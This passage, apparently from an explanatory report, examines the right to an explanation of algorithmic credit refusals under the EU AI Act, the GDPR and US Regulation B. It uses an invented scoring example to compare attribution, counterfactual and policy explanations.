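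The date from which people can use Article 86 is hard to establish. The AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, along with most of the duties of their makers and users. The new date for credit scoring and the other uses listed with it is 2 December 2027. The amendment did not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The law firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions the amendment did not postpone apply from August 2026.

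The right to an explanation under Article 86 already exists on paper, but it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk don't yet apply. An applicant who invoked it in December 2026 would therefore probably fail. Under another amended provision, the Act doesn't bind organisations that make or use a high-risk system that was on the market before those rules start, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. So a private bank that kept an old scoring model unchanged might not owe her an explanation under Article 86 even in 2028, though it might still owe her one under the GDPR. These are inferences from the wording, and a court could interpret the provisions differently.

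The duty has nonetheless begun to appear in advice to companies. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), published on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry (the Sozialministerium), calls the right to explanation a central pillar of responsible AI use. It gives a similar reason to the Court of Justice's, that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

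### Notices of refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to a statement of the reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. According to the CFPB's summary in *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the reasons must be "specific", include the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal, and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The last condition, like the European phrase "actually applied", requires explanations to be faithful.

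Regulation B also states that a lender may not simply cite its internal standards or policies, or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score, as the reason for its decision. But according to the regulation's official commentary, the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had not lived at her address long enough.

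According to the circular, these notices help prevent and identify discrimination, because lenders have to account for their decisions. They also let consumers improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes. Both purposes are close to what Buchholz's Anne needed when the bank misread her salary.

The CFPB issued two circulars about applying these rules to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that a lender that uses a complex algorithm to refuse applicants can't excuse a missing or vague reason by saying that its model is too complicated to understand. In the 2023 circular, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the agency's sample form if the real reason was something else.

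Neither circular is in force. The CFPB (2025) withdrew many of its guidance documents on 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular among them. Withdrawing guidance does not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, but they no longer have the agency's written view of what that means for a neural network. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026), a trade article from July, reports that the agency says using machine-learning models does not relieve lenders of their disclosure duties. Its position on this point seems much the same as before the withdrawal.

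According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 also removes the "effects test" from Regulation B, narrows a ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes. Removing the effects test affects what an applicant can do with a refusal notice, although none of these changes concerns the notice's content. Under the test, a lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender applied the same rule to everyone. If a notice now shows that an applicant's postcode counted against her, and that postcode correlates with race, she can no longer rely on the unequal effect alone under Regulation B.

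### One refusal explained in different ways

An invented example shows how much the choice of explanation matters. A bank starts each applicant at 100 points. It adds 1 point for every 20 euros of monthly income, subtracts 1 point for every 100 euros of debt, subtracts 20 points for each late payment in the past two years, and adds or subtracts points for the applicant's postcode. It lends to anyone with at least 120 points. The bank refuses an applicant who scores 105. One of the two late payments on her file belongs to another woman with the same name, but the bank doesn't know this.

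The last two columns of the table show how her points differ from the average for all applicants and from the average for applicants who only just passed.

| Factor | Her file | Her points | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Monthly income | 2,400 euros | +120 | −10 | +5 |
| Debts | 6,000 euros | −60 | −10 | +5 |
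| Late payments | 2 | −40 | −30 | −5 |
| Postcode | | −15 | −15 | −20 |
| Total | | 105 | −65 | −15 |

**Feature attribution.** The bank could send her the scores in the fourth column. Because its formula only adds and subtracts, these are also her Shapley values if the software treats the features as independent. She would learn that late payments hurt her most and that her postcode also counted against her. But the order depends on whom she is compared with. If she is compared with applicants who just passed, her postcode is the main reason and late payments matter little. The official commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to choose the principal reasons using either comparison, so two honest lenders with the same formula could give her different reasons.

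The attribution might not help her find the mistake. She did pay late once, so "late payments" would look like a fair criticism. She would notice the error only if the bank also told her that its file listed two late payments. She also couldn't tell from a score of −30 whether one fewer late payment would have changed the outcome.

The bank could give her a **counterfactual explanation** by telling her that it would have approved the loan if her debts had been 1,500 euros lower. This is true and gives her something to aim for, but it hides both the wrongly recorded late payment and the effect of her postcode. Three other statements would be equally true: the bank would have approved her if her income had been 300 euros higher, if she had lost no points for her postcode, or if her file had shown one late payment instead of two. The last would show her that her file was wrong and that she was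 refused the loan because of the mistake.

A bank that gave only the statement about debts would have trouble meeting the European standard, since the applicant would not learn which other data it had used. All four statements together are still short enough for a letter, and they come much closer to what the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested, which was that CK might be told how far changes in her data would have led to a different result. With dozens of interacting features, the bank would have to choose among a huge number of possible changes, and its choice would again determine what the applicant could find out.

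**Statement of policy.** The bank could instead write that it lends to applicants with at least 120 points and awards points for income, debts, payment record and postcode. The applicant would learn that it uses postcodes and could object to that on principle. A journalist or a regulator might find this more useful than any explanation of a single case, because the policy applies to everyone. But it doesn't cover her own file, so she could not tell whether the bank had applied the policy correctly or what had decided the outcome. In the United States, a notice that gave only the policy would be unlawful.

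The four counterfactuals are the best of the three explanations for contesting this refusal, provided the bank gives all of them. They reveal the payment error and the use of the postcode, and show that the error was decisive. The attribution also reveals the use of the postcode, and would reveal the error if the bank added the recorded values. Under the GDPR, the applicant could also have found the error without an explanation by asking for a copy of her data, but she would not have known that it led to the refusal.

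Objecting to the postcode is harder, because the bank has made no mistake about it. The applicant would have to argue from a law or a principle that where she lives is a bad reason to refuse her.

She also has to trust that the bank used the formula it describes. CK had good reason not to trust what the agency told her. A court or a data protection authority can obtain the model, change one entry in the file and run it again, which neither woman can do.
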